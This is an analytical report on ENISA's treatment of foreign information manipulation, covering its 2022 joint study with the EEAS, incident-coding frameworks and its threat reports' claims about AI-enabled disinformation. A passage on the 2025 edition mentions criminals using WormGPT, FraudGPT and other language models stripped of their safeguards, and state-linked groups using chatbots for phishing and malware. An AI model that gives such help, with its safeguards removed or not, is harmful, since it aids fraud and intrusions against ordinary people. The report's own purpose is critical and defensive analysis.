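# ENISA on AI-enabled disinformation, foreign information manipulation and election cybersecurity

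## Why a cybersecurity agency deals with disinformation

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises EU institutions and member states on protecting networks, devices and data. Most of its work concerns threats such as ransomware, stolen data and attacks that knock websites offline. Since 2021 it has also counted disinformation, false or misleading content spread on purpose, among the main threats in its *Threat Landscape*, a yearly report covering July to June. In December 2022 it published a joint study of foreign information manipulation with the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), and it later helped prepare for cyberattacks on the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Its reports also warn about text, images and voices made with artificial intelligence, though it is open to question how far those warnings rested on observed cases.

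### ENISA and the EEAS

The EU founded ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The joint study *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, 2022) lists the agency's tasks. ENISA contributes to EU cyber policy, supports certification schemes that make digital products more trustworthy, shares knowledge and helps member states build up their skills. It also collects public information about incidents and runs exercises in which officials rehearse an attack. None of these tasks allows it to remove a post, fine a platform or rule on whether a claim is true. Its influence on disinformation is indirect. It can explain how an operation gets hold of accounts and web domains, and tell the people who run elections how to protect theirs.

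The EEAS has conducted the EU's common foreign and security policy since 2011. Its Strategic Communication Division leads the work on foreign disinformation and has a mandate to analyse the information environment, according to *Cybersecurity & Foreign Interference in the EU Information Ecosystem*, ENISA's press release for the joint study. That mandate dates from March 2015, when EU leaders asked for a plan to challenge Russian disinformation campaigns. By 2022 the division was recording incidents systematically. In its activity report for that year, the EEAS counted almost 400 incidents and gave its 2023 budget as €14.6 million. It also runs the Rapid Alert System, through which EU institutions and member states have exchanged information about such campaigns since March 2019.

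EU diplomats monitor the stories, the channels that spread them and the states behind them, and can propose responses up to sanctions. ENISA contributes its knowledge of intrusions and how to report them in a standard format.

### What counts as FIMI

The two bodies share a concept, foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed it as a more accurate term than "disinformation" for what foreign actors do, and EEAS (2026) still uses nearly the same definition. Its elements count in combination:

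- Mostly non-illegal. Terrorist content and hate speech break the law, whereas FIMI keeps largely to what the law permits. It can still follow a crime, as when hackers steal emails and others then spread them.
- A threat, actual or potential, to values, procedures and political processes, such as free elections.
- Manipulative. The EEAS has in mind false claims, but also fake accounts, fake websites, forged letters, harassment and the censorship of critical voices.
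- Intentional. The EEAS concedes that intent is hard to prove and proposes to infer it from an actor's repeated use of the same combination of methods.
- Coordinated, for instance when government officials, state media and state-controlled organisations push in the same direction.
- The work of state or non-state actors, including proxies whose link to a foreign power may be secret.

The example of a wrong polling date shows how FIMI differs from older terms. A voter who forwards the date in good faith spreads misinformation. A local activist who invents it to keep opponents at home spreads disinformation, but this is not FIMI because no foreign actor is involved. If a foreign agency sets up a hundred false local accounts to circulate the date, that is both disinformation and FIMI. If the same accounts circulated an accurate story about a minister's expenses, that would be FIMI but not disinformation.

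The last case explains much of the preference for judging behaviour rather than truth. ENISA (2025) describes operations that put a genuine statement by an EU official in a misleading context, and a fact-checker who looked only at the quotation would find nothing wrong with it. Magonara and Malatras point out that responses differ too, since exposing the people responsible makes sense against an organised campaign but not against citizens who merely believed something false. Hénin (2023), in *FIMI*, a paper for the non-profit group EU DisinfoLab, adds a political reason. The European Commission finds it awkward to engage with content that is often political, and member states disagree about content and culprits, but they could all accept a clinical description of methods.

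### A vocabulary for behaviour

Judging behaviour requires a way to describe it, and the EEAS borrowed one from cybersecurity, where analysts break attacks down into tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A procedure is a specific combination of techniques, which may be distinctive enough to point to a particular attacker. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts the known behaviour of hackers in this way. One of its tactics is Initial Access, which means gaining a first foothold in a network. One technique for doing so is spearphishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to the victim.

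DISARM applies the same structure to disinformation campaigns. Its "Red" part lists what attackers do and its "Blue" part lists possible countermeasures. An analyst can record under the tactic Develop Content that the operators wrote false articles, and under Maximise Exposure that they posted them on many platforms. If a group breaks into a newspaper's account and publishes a forged story there, ATT&CK has codes for the break-in and DISARM has codes for the story and its spread. Magonara and Malatras found that either catalogue alone missed part of such cases. The codes in both catalogues record what the attackers did, but don't measure how many people saw or believed the story.

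### The category in the yearly reports

ENISA first covered the subject in 2021 under the category "Disinformation – Misinformation", which included both deliberate falsehoods and honest mistakes. Two years later, ENISA (2023) renamed the category "information manipulation" and made it one of eight prime threats, to be studied regardless of origin. It reasoned that manipulation clearly implies malicious intent and so matches the other threats in the report. That reasoning holds for ransomware but less well for threats to internet availability, another of the eight, which in ENISA's account include cyclones and earthquakes.

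The 2023 data covered less than the new label did. Most of the incidents came from the EEAS, which looks for foreign activity by particular strategic actors, and a filter then kept only those that matched cybersecurity keywords such as "phishing" and "defacement". The vast majority concerned Russia's war against Ukraine. ENISA thought this probably reflected a real trend, but acknowledged that the way the data were collected could have produced it. Domestic manipulation was within the chapter's scope but was unlikely to appear in the sample.

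The word "foreign" returned in the 2025 edition, in a chapter that ENISA wrote jointly with the EEAS's strategic communication staff. The chapter covers 86 operations against EU bodies and public institutions in member states. In 52 of them, the analysts recognised at least one known "information manipulation set", the EEAS's term for the digital footprint of a persistent operation whose author may be unknown. The most active set, with 18 cases, was the Russia-aligned Matryoshka, which makes videos that impersonate public institutions and media. The chapter classifies all this using only the DISARM framework and does not argue why it belongs in a cybersecurity report. The cooperation has continued, as the September 2026 edition acknowledges the same EEAS staff (ENISA, 2026).

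### The integrity argument

In 2023, ENISA argued that information manipulation is a cybersecurity threat because it directly affects the integrity of information. Integrity (nobody alters data without authority) is one of the three classic goals of information security, along with confidentiality (only the right people can read the data) and availability (the data are there when needed). ENISA added that a distorted picture of events can mislead the people who respond to a crisis, and that manipulation is often one step in a larger attack, which may also involve flooding a website with traffic to take it down (a DDoS attack). It also said that such operations abuse other security principles, including authenticity.

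The claim about integrity is the boldest of these and the hardest to defend. Security engineers normally use the word for a property of data in a system. Changing the figures in a vote-counting database violates integrity in this sense, because the data no longer match what authorised staff entered. A false article that someone publishes on his own website misleads readers but doesn't violate it, since the server holds exactly what its owner put there. ENISA supports its wider reading with the ATT&CK entry on data manipulation, in which adversaries insert, delete or alter data to influence outside events. But that entry belongs to a tactic about interfering with a target's own systems and data, so it covers the database but not the article.

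Some disinformation operations involve cybersecurity breaches in the ordinary sense. Hackers who take over an authoritative account and post from it are tampering with a system, and those who steal and leak documents are breaching confidentiality, as ENISA notes. Authenticity, the assurance that a source is who it appears to be, covers still more operations. The Russia-aligned operation Doppelgänger has built large numbers of fake domains that imitate real news outlets. It moves them to new hosts and addresses after each takedown, and tracking domains is routine work for cybersecurity analysts.

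Much of the rest needs no intrusion. The methods in the 2025 chapter are mainly inauthentic news articles, fabricated investigations, quotations taken out of context, false documents presented as leaks, and amplification by state-controlled channels, all of which could be used against a ministry whose systems were perfectly secure.

There is better support for the claim that manipulation and cyberattacks occur together. In the 2023 data, self-proclaimed hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) carried out the great majority of the manipulation incidents linked to a DDoS attack, real or claimed. Sometimes the link is only a report of a hack. After the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, a conspiracy theory blamed Britain, based on a text message that British officials had supposedly sent to their American counterparts. Reports that hackers had got into British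 officials' phones lent the theory credibility, although that hack would have been discovered before the explosions and so could not have been the source of the message. Cases like these show that manipulation and cyberattacks do occur together, but not how often, because the keyword filter selected incidents for their cyber element.

The evidence for the crisis-response argument is weaker. Matryoshka blamed the European power cut of April 2025 on EU sanctions against Russia, which shows how quickly an operation can exploit an emergency, but ENISA reports no effect on the emergency response.

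Researchers outside the agency have argued for the same conclusion on other grounds. *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* (2023) notes that the security community has debated the question for years, and agrees with ENISA largely because disinformation has become so potent. That is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it does not settle which profession should deal with it. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) offers a more promising argument by grouping phishing and disinformation together as "social cyber attacks". Phishing exploits the trust of one person or organisation, while disinformation exploits the way a whole public interprets events, and security teams have always treated phishing as their responsibility. The comparison is limited, however, because phishing usually gives the attacker access to a system, whereas a false article usually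 only influences opinion.

ENISA's position is more modest than its argument about integrity. It acknowledges that the link between cybersecurity and disinformation is "often debated" and that cybersecurity alone could not solve the problem. It argues that good security practice makes the information environment sounder. That seems right for hijacked accounts, leaks and cloned websites, and it does not depend on stretching the meaning of "integrity".

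### Objections to the concept of FIMI

Critics of FIMI have mostly targeted the EEAS, but their objections also apply to ENISA, which adopted the same definition. Proto, Lamoso‐González and Bouza García (2025), in *The EU's FIMI Turn*, accept that Russia and others use information as a weapon. They object that the concept is circular, because if analysts assume that Russia always intends to manipulate, anything from a Russian source counts as FIMI, whether it is true or false. In their view, the concept moves public debate into the domain of warfare, treats European audiences as passive targets and suits the EEAS, whose mandate is foreign affairs. They also ask whether the EU would apply the term to Elon Musk's support for the AfD party in Germany's 2025 election.

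On paper, the definition addresses this concern, because behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated as well as foreign. Hénin, who welcomes the concept, stresses that routine diplomatic influence falls outside it. The definition is harder to apply in practice. ENISA's 2025 chapter includes a press release in which Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the President of the European Commission of pressing Romania to arrest a far-right politician. Because the service published it under its own name, the press release is open propaganda. The better reason to call the episode FIMI is that Russian and Belarusian state media then repeated the accusation, and Portal Kombat, a network of websites that amplifies such material, spread it further. An analyst who coded the press release as FIMI without considering this amplification would be doing what Proto and colleagues fear.

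Their complaint that the EU applies the framework only to Russia and China is weaker now, because the 2025 chapter also covers Iran-aligned operations and a campaign resembling one that French authorities had linked to the Baku Initiative Group. The chapter has no comparable coverage of friendly governments or wealthy individuals.

The term "foreign" is also hard to apply. The research project SAUFEX raises the question of how anyone can be sure that disinformation comes from abroad, and Hénin observes that foreign actors increasingly work through local proxies because this obscures the origin. The EEAS recorded 540 FIMI incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. For the other 65%, it relies on looser signs, such as links to covert networks that serve either state's interests. Those signs may be good, but labelling these incidents "foreign" depends on an analyst's inference.

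Governments have not agreed on the term either. The *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026), written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, finds "significant terminological confusion" and no uniform understanding among the organisation's member states. It nevertheless calls the choice between free speech and action against FIMI a "false dichotomy", arguing that such operations are not a legitimate exercise of rights. That argument is persuasive when investigators have correctly identified an operation, but it helps less with a citizen who repeats the same opinion because he holds it. The study says that an expression does not lose protection merely because it echoes a FIMI narrative, and that a domestic speaker should count as a foreign "proxy" only under clear and strict legal criteria. The EEAS's 2021 paper describes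 covert proxies as people or groups whom a foreign actor secretly finances and controls, but gives no test for proving such a link.

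## The 2022 joint study of 33 incidents

ENISA's joint study, *Foreign Information Manipulation Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity*, came out on 8 December 2022. Magonara and Malatras wrote it at ENISA with the EEAS's strategic communication staff. They tested on 33 real incidents whether analysts could record a technical attack and the story it supported in a single scheme. They call the result a proof of concept, and they warn twice, both times under the word "IMPORTANT", that the statistics depend on a small set of incidents.

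### Choosing and coding the events

ENISA collects public reports of cyber incidents from around the world, giving priority to those that directly affect the EU. From the reports for January 2020 to mid-June 2022, the analysts selected 33 events whose motive they judged to be the manipulation of information. Some cases were hard to judge. Most phishing emails contain a lie, so the analysts counted phishing only when it helped to manipulate public debate, for example by giving the attackers an account from which to spread a story.

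The analysts used the neutral word "event" because some of their sources covered a single incident and others a whole operation made up of many incidents. They did not merge events that seemed related, so one operation could enter the sample more than once. They also could not tell at the outset which events met the EEAS's definition of FIMI. After the coding they concluded that some did not, but they don't say how many.

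ENISA's yearly report normally names only the sector an attack affected. For disinformation, Magonara and Malatras recorded a primary and a secondary target, because attackers often use the immediate victim to reach someone else. When an attacker takes over a social media account, the account holder is the primary target and the followers are the secondary target. The table applies the scheme to an invented case, in which a hacker steals the password to a defence ministry's account and announces that conscription starts on Monday.

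| Category | Possible entries | The hijacked ministry account |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Sectors from an open cyber-intelligence list and from EU law on essential services | Primary: government. Secondary: citizens |
| Victim | Private sector, government or country, public, individual | Primary: government. Secondary: public |
| Impact | Financial, availability, reputation, social, political | Primary: reputation. Secondary: social |
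| Severity | 1: stays within the network that launched it. 2: spreads beyond that network. 3: leads to harmless action offline, such as a peaceful demonstration. 4: leads to real-world harm | 2, if strangers share the post but nobody acts on it |
| Duration | Under a week, a week to a month, over a month | Under a week |
| Actor | State, non-state or proxy, with technical or political attribution, or no attribution | No attribution |
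| Motive | Geopolitical, disruption, ideological, monetisation, other | Disruption |
| TTPs | Tactics from ATT&CK (hacking) and DISARM (disinformation) | ATT&CK: Initial Access. DISARM: Develop Content, Establish Legitimacy |

Some of these entries need more information than a public report usually contains. The secondary target depends on what the attacker intended, and Magonara and Malatras concede that secondary effects are "often speculative". Rating severity requires a judgement about causes. To move the conscription hoax from level 2 to level 3, an analyst has to know that people demonstrated because of the hoax. Magonara and Malatras do not report testing whether two analysts would code the same event the same way. The study also has no entry for the platform that carried the story, although ENISA's expert working group suggested adding one.

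### Results

In 18 of the 33 events, the direct target was a body connected with the state, such as a government department, a political party, a legislature or the armed forces. Citizens were seldom the direct target, but they were the secondary target in 19 events. The results for victims were similar, with governments as primary victims in 17 events and the public or individuals as secondary victims in 22. Magonara and Malatras also found enough attacks on media organisations to argue that security analysts should treat the media as a critical sector, as they do energy and transport.

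The great majority of events had low or medium severity. This is hard to interpret because the sample included only publicly reported events, and an operation that nobody outside its own network noticed was unlikely to be reported. The study also describes medium severity inconsistently. Its definition requires some action in the real world, but its results describe medium events as not leading to "prominent actions" there.

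Ten events lasted more than a month, and all ten were operations with several incidents. The analysts had low confidence in the duration figures because a short event might have been part of a longer, unidentified operation. About two thirds of the motives they recorded were geopolitics or disruption, and few were financial. They found no attribution for about two thirds of the events. In 13 events, they could not establish which asset the attackers had affected, which is a serious gap in a study of how hacking contributes to disinformation.

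The sample is too small for fine comparisons. Eighteen out of 33 is 55%, but even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 70%. Because the sample was not random, its figures describe only what ENISA's monitoring picked up and are a poor guide to how often disinformation operations in general attack governments.

### The joint mapping

The study's most original part is its attempt to connect the two catalogues of TTPs. The analysts assigned several DISARM and several ATT&CK tactics to each event. Seven DISARM tactics came up at least ten times, as did three ATT&CK tactics: Resource Development (obtaining accounts, domains and tools), Initial Access (getting into a network) and Impact (disrupting or altering systems and data). An annex lists the ATT&CK tactics that occurred most often with each DISARM tactic.

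| DISARM tactic | Resource Development | Impact | Initial Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop Content | 52 | 25 | 14 |
| Establish Legitimacy | 43 | 17 | 21 |
| Select Channels and Affordances | 33 | 9 | 13 |
| Establish Social Assets | 28 | 15 | not in the top three |
| Plan Objectives | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Maximise Exposure | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Develop Narratives | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The 52 in the first row must count some events more than once, because there were only 33. The most likely reason is that a tactic covers many techniques. For example, an operation might forge a letter and doctor a photograph, which are two ways of developing content, and also steal an account and register a domain, which are two ways of obtaining resources. An analyst who counted every combination would enter four for that pair of tactics. The study doesn't explain how it counted, and it calls the annex figures "techniques"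 in one place and "tactics" in another. Either way, readers can't work out from the 52 what share of events involved Resource Development.

Resource Development is also a broad category. In ATT&CK it covers creating and buying resources as well as stealing them, so registering a web address for a fake newspaper counts even though it involves no attack. DISARM's Establish Social Assets covers many of the same activities, including creating social media accounts, so some of the overlap between the catalogues follows from their definitions. Initial Access is a better sign of an intrusion, and its counts are much lower.

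The figures also do not link particular kinds of cyber activity to particular stages of a disinformation campaign. Resource Development makes up between 50% and 63% of the three largest counts for every DISARM tactic, from planning to dissemination. Operations could need accounts and domains throughout, or the code could only have been common enough to appear with every tactic.

Magonara and Malatras coded tactics because their sources were often too vague to identify techniques. As a result, a forged image would fall under Develop Content whether a person had edited it by hand or a program had generated it. The study's text contains no analysis of artificial intelligence and mentions it only by including the AI Act in a list of EU laws and policies. Some of the 33 operations may still have used AI, but the study provides no evidence for ENISA's later warnings about it. Its data end in June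 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Cybersecurity and attribution

Magonara and Malatras conclude that cybersecurity seems "particularly important" in establishing who is behind an operation, because every attribution in the sample relied on a cybersecurity analysis. About 11 events had an attribution. To judge whether the analysis made the difference, we would also need to know how many of the other 22 or so events had a similar analysis that led to no attribution, which the study does not report. If security analysts had examined all 33 events, every attributed event would have had an analysis anyway, and only about one in three analyses would have led to an attribution. The way ENISA found the events makes this a real possibility, since cyber monitoring tends to pick up cases that security researchers have already worked on.

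The study's category of technical attribution is also wide, covering both statements by victims, such as social media platforms, and independent research by civil society groups. A platform may identify an operation from login records, which is recognisably security work, while a research group may rely on the wording of the posts or on who paid for the advertisements.

It is easier to accept the weaker conclusion that technical traces help to link parts of an operation that its organisers want to keep apart. The EEAS has since built much of its method on such links, including those between websites that share operators and traffic. Even so, it could not attribute 86% of the roughly 3,000 channels it mapped for 2025, which were merely aligned with a state. Another 9.5% were official state channels or state-controlled outlets, and 4.5% had links to a state.

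An EU call for research proposals, CORDIS's *Detecting, analysing and countering foreign information manipulation and interference*, treats the matter as unsettled. It asks researchers to examine what technical attribution requires, how practical catalogues such as DISARM are and what pitfalls they have, and to what extent FIMI occurs together with cyberattacks. A sample drawn from cyber monitoring could not answer the last question.

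### Cyberattacks as a warning sign

The study's other main conclusion is that cyberattacks feature mostly in the early stages of an operation, so detecting one could give early warning of disinformation. ENISA cites clear cases of this: hack-and-leak episodes, in which the theft must precede the publication, and the hijacking of authoritative accounts, which lends credibility to whatever the hijacker posts next. Anyone who spots the theft or hijacking in time can warn the public before the story spreads.

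For the sample as a whole, the evidence about timing is indirect. Magonara and Malatras report no dates for the attacks and the publications that followed. They infer the order from the catalogues, where obtaining resources and developing content come before maximising exposure. Summing the three figures in each annex row does show a fall from 91 for Develop Content to 29 for Maximise Exposure, but part of that fall may reflect how often the analysts assigned each DISARM tactic. The most common cyber code, Resource Development, is by definition a preparatory stage, so it would look early in almost any set of cases.

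Even if the study had firmly established that cyberattacks come before disinformation, they would not be a useful warning of it. The study started from disinformation events and looked back for cyber activity. A defender who sees a cyberattack has to estimate the chance that disinformation will follow, and most attacks have nothing to do with disinformation. Suppose a security team detects 10,000 stolen passwords in a year and ten of them feed a disinformation operation. If the team raised the alarm every time, it would be wrong in 9,990 cases, even if every disinformation operation began with a stolen password. Testing whether cyberattacks predict disinformation would require a comparison group of ordinary cyberattacks, which the study did not have.

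The claim is more plausible for narrower signals. A break-in at a news agency's publishing system shortly before an election is a much better lead than a stolen password in general. So is a new web address one letter away from a national newspaper's, though criminals also register such addresses for fraud. The study's advice fits these narrower signals better than its general claim does. It recommends training for prominent people in government and the media, whose accounts give a false story the most credibility, and cites the 2024 European elections as a reason to act quickly.

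### What became of the recommendations

Magonara and Malatras mainly asked for more consistent incident reporting across the two fields, a common data format, a centre for sharing information about FIMI, and closer work between the EU's cybersecurity and disinformation teams before the 2024 elections. ENISA later helped prepare for those elections. The closest result on reporting seems to be the joint chapter in ENISA's 2025 *Threat Landscape*, which brings the two fields together only after the events. ENISA reused the study's method in 2023, but the 2025 chapter did not use ATT&CK.

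The data format, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), has done best. Security teams use it to exchange information about attacks in a form that computers can process. STIX breaks a case into standard objects, such as an attacker, a technique, a victim and a web address, and records how they are related. In the invented ministry case, one object would stand for the hijacked account and another for the theft of its password. If a second ministry then reported a theft from the same web address, software could connect the two cases without anyone reading both reports. DISARM's techniques already existed in STIX form when the study appeared.

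The recommendation partly endorsed existing practice, since in 2022 the EEAS was already recording its own incidents in what it calls "common, open data standards". In May 2023 the EU and the United States adopted a shared standard made up of DISARM, STIX and OpenCTI, an open-source platform for storing and exchanging such records. The Trade and Technology Council's *Foreign information manipulation and interference in third countries* announced the agreement and promised more efficient sharing "when fully operational". Later that year, OASIS Open's *OASIS Mobilizes Open Source Community to Combat the Spread of Disinformation* (2023) announced a separate project to develop data exchange standards for influence campaigns. By its second threat report, the EEAS was applying DISARM and STIX systematically, and it encoded all its incidents from 2025 in STIX.

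A common format cannot make up for data that investigators never obtained. Of the roughly 43,000 pieces of content that the EEAS recorded in 2025, 88% were on the platform X. The EEAS attributes this partly to networks of fake accounts there and partly to easier access to X's data. Most of the other large platforms restrict access, so a well-coded database may still contain little about them.

The information-sharing centre also exists, though in a different form from the one the study described. Information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, are common in cybersecurity, where organisations in the same sector use them to share what they know about attacks. The EEAS planned a project for 2023 to explore one for FIMI. The EEAS (2024) reported that the resulting FIMI-ISAC began in 2023, but its activity report for 2025 (EEAS, 2026) gives the year as 2024. According to FIMI-ISAC, the centre's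 first collective report uses STIX, DISARM and OpenCTI to combine members' findings on elections. One member, the Global Disinformation Index, announced the report on 21 October 2024 in *FIMI-ISAC Collective Findings Report on 2024 European Elections* (2024), more than four months after the elections.

Magonara and Malatras had wanted governments, civil society and private industry to discuss the centre with the cybersecurity community, so that it would fit with that community's existing structures. The FIMI-ISAC is mainly a network of civil society groups. The project description *FIMI Defenders For Election Integrity* says that the FIMI-ISAC helps its members act against FIMI rather than acting independently. Ten organisations are carrying out that project with money from a Google charitable fund, and have published assessments of elections in Germany, Poland and elsewhere. They are also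 building a tool to convert data from different social media platforms into a single format, which has to be done before STIX can be useful. The project runs until January 2027, according to EU DisinfoLab. Governments have the Rapid Alert System, and in 2025 the EEAS added an internal hub for early warnings. The EEAS describes the FIMI-ISAC as still "evolving towards" a mature, autonomous body.

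## What the yearly threat reports found about AI, deepfakes and chatbots

ENISA published its latest *Threat Landscape* on 22 September 2026. It covers 2025, as ENISA has switched from July-to-June reporting to the calendar year. According to the executive summary, criminals, state-linked hackers and the "information manipulation sets" tracked by the EEAS all continued to build AI into their activities that year. ENISA gives no figure for this use of AI, although it puts DDoS attacks at 51.3% of recorded activity. In the accompanying press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, it forecasts that attackers will make more use of emerging AI models.

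ENISA gives no figure, but this position is firmer than the one it held three years earlier, when it could not tell from its incident data whether anyone was misusing AI on a large scale.

### The warning of October 2023

ENISA published the 2023 edition on 19 October 2023, less than eight months before the European Parliament elections, and announced it in a press release titled *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*. In the text, ENISA asks readers to be alert to the "potential misuse" of chatbots in phishing, information manipulation and cybercrime. This is more cautious than the headline, where "rise" implies that the agency had measured an increase. ENISA adds that several older techniques take much less effort and still work very well, such as malicious adverts and manipulated search results, which criminals use to lure people to harmful websites. The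 agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, spoke in the release about secure infrastructure and reliable information and did not mention AI.

The report itself was even more cautious. ENISA wrote that the incidents it covered had "not revealed sufficient information to assess conclusively" whether misuse of AI on an exponential scale had occurred. Many of the incidents involved supposedly leaked documents or images. These seemed to be mostly cheap fakes, which are media edited with simple tools or put in a false context, such as an old photograph of a flood reposted as if it were taken yesterday. ENISA could not rule out that AI had played a part in some of them.

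The coverage missed this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Warns of Rising AI Manipulation Ahead of Upcoming European Elections* reported that, according to ENISA, the "increased use of AI for malicious purposes" made vigilance more necessary. Readers would have taken this as a finding about what attackers were already doing.

ENISA had good reason to warn early. ChatGPT had been public for only seven months when the reporting period ended, and a security agency that waits for proof of harm will often be too late. But the incidents did not show a trend, and ENISA could have warned about what might happen without a headline about one.

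### The feared mechanisms

ENISA sorted its concerns by actors, behaviour and content. It adapted this scheme from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a paper on how language models could change propaganda. The table compares the paper's main concerns with what ENISA reported from its incidents.

| | Feared effect of AI | What ENISA reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
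| Actors | Lower costs allow more groups to run campaigns, and make it easier for firms to sell them as a service | Disinformation for hire continued |
| Behaviour | Operators automate writing and posting, and chatbots argue with people individually | Fake accounts and bots were common |
| Content | Messages fit their audience better and repeat each other less, so they are harder to detect | Mostly cheap fakes, with the role of AI unclear |

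Investigators often discover a network because its accounts post the same sentences. A language model can reword every post, which removes that clue.

Some experts ENISA cited doubted that fabricated content was the main problem, because people had learned to be wary of edited photographs and could learn to be wary of new fabrications too. ENISA was more worried about speed, volume and persuasion tailored to one person. A chatbot could ask a farmer why he is angry about fuel prices, build a false claim around his answer and respond to his doubts, while holding thousands of similar conversations. To support this concern, ENISA cited testimony to the US Congress by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a newspaper article in which experts warned about elections. Both sources made informed predictions, but neither documented such a campaign.

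The argument that AI makes disinformation cheaper is better supported. ENISA cited a *Wired* article about a disinformation machine that cost $400 to build. But cheap production does not guarantee an audience, as another case in the same chapter illustrates. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, investigated a campaign it called RRN, better known as Doppelgänger. Between June 2022 and May 2023, it observed the registration of 355 web domains that imitated news outlets. The operators spread links to them through networks of fake accounts, paid for posts that only selected users could see, and redirected visitors according to their location. A language model could have written articles for those websites, but the operators would still have needed the domains, accounts and adverts, so free writing would have saved only part of the budget.

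### What the 2023 cases could show

ENISA's strongest example of a deepfake having an effect was an image posted on Twitter in May 2023 that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon. ENISA called it evidence of "the power of a deepfake on a large scale" because it had influenced stock markets. The example shows that a false image can move prices before anyone checks it, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. According to the Euronews report that ENISA cited, verified accounts spread the story, which gave it part of its credibility. An old photograph of smoke above a similar building might have had the same effect. ENISA did not link the image to a foreign operation.

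The chapter also mentions several apparent deepfake videos from the war in Ukraine. In one, a fake Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was under attack. These videos show that people were using the technology in the war, but a few famous cases aren't enough to tell how common it was.

The main sample was not much help with that either, because it included only incidents that matched cybersecurity keywords. A thousand AI-written posts from ordinary accounts would not have matched, so ENISA could have missed the kind of flood it feared. The lack of AI cases in the sample is therefore poor evidence that there were few of them.

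ENISA noted that websites were already publishing AI-generated news with little human oversight, and cited a count of over 350 such sites by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. This is direct evidence of cheap automated publishing, but not of foreign interference. False stories can also earn advertising money by attracting clicks, as ENISA explained elsewhere in the chapter.

### AI in the 2025 edition

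By October 2025, ENISA was calling AI "a defining element of the threat landscape". It said attackers had previously used consumer AI tools to try to improve existing operations, without any breakthrough in what they could do. It was now worried about the stand-alone malicious AI systems that had appeared since the start of 2025.

The evidence is in a two-page section headed "Predictable use of AI", and almost all of it concerns hacking and fraud. Attackers used language models to write phishing emails and malware, and used deepfakes to impersonate people in phone and online scams. Some used WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar tools, which are language models altered or stripped of their safeguards. Criminals also set up fake websites for popular AI products such as DeepSeek and infected the computers of people who tried to download them. The section gives no examples of disinformation campaigns,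 though elsewhere the report mentions "AI-driven misinformation" in connection with Romania's annulled presidential election.

ENISA relied on reports by Google and OpenAI for its account of how groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Gemini and ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants. These companies can see what users ask their models to do, which is better evidence than guessing from a finished text whether AI wrote it. But they can see only how their own services are used, so they have no record of what a group does with a model it runs on its own computers.

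The evidence for stand-alone malicious systems is weaker. ENISA's example is Xanthorox AI, which supposedly runs on local servers to avoid detection. ENISA opens the section by presenting such systems as fact, but calls them "allegedly stand-alone" when it gives the example.

The joint chapter on foreign information manipulation has a more explicit limitation. According to the report's methodology, all the incidents in the EEAS sample had suspected links, to different degrees, to Russian operations. They reflect the EEAS's priorities and "should not be used to draw conclusions about general trends". The chapter also describes Iran-aligned activity, so the statement about Russian links presumably covers only the incidents the EEAS supplied. Either way, the chapter's 86 operations cannot show how much foreign manipulation involves AI.

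ENISA warns in its methodology that more reporting about a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than an increase in attacks. This applies to AI because few subjects attracted more interest in 2025, and ENISA collected most of its incidents from public reports.

### The "over 80%" figure

The 2025 edition gives two versions of a statistic about AI in phishing, both qualified with "reportedly". The executive summary says that AI-supported phishing campaigns made up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide" by early 2025. The section on AI says that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent".

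These claims differ because social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, includes fraudulent phone calls, text messages and fake job offers as well as emails. Suppose a security company records 1,000 social engineering attempts, of which 600 are phishing emails, and 480 of those emails used AI. AI then features in 80% of the phishing emails, but AI-supported phishing makes up only 48% of the social engineering attempts. The summary's version would be true only if phishing emails made up nearly all social engineering, or if some other source supported it.

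The footnote in the section on AI cites a 2025 report on phishing trends by KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training and software. The company has access to a great deal of phishing email, but it also benefits when customers believe that the threat is growing. The phrase "to some extent" would include an email that a chatbot wrote entirely, and might include one whose spelling a chatbot had corrected. Many honest office workers now use AI in the same ways, so the figure does not measure whether AI made the emails more successful.

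A high share of AI use in phishing emails also does not imply a high share in disinformation such as false news stories, which different people produce for different purposes.

### Invented sources

Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany found invented sources in two reports that ENISA published in late 2025. In one of them, 26 of the 492 footnotes, or about 5%, were wrong. At that rate, about two of the 34 footnotes in the 2025 threat report's section on AI would be wrong.

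ENISA has since issued a corrected version of the 2025 *Threat Landscape* with a log of changes. The EEAS supplied the incidents for the chapter on foreign information manipulation from its own monitoring, so an invented web address in a footnote would not change the number of incidents. It would matter more for the description of an individual operation, because readers can check the description only through the footnote.

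The 2026 edition opens with a disclaimer in which ENISA says that it used AI in a limited way to collect and process data, that experts checked the results, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. ENISA also says that every reference was accessible at the time of publication. This should keep out nonexistent sources, but it does not guarantee that a real source supports the sentence that cites it. For example, the KnowBe4 report cited for the 80% figure exists, but the corrected 2025 edition still contains both versions of the claim.

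### The evidence for 2025

The 2026 *Threat Landscape* draws on 8,257 incidents, according to *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026). The previous edition had 4,875, but both cover the first half of 2025, and the increase does not measure AI use specifically. The EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026), published in March and also covering 2025, is a better source for measuring AI in information manipulation.

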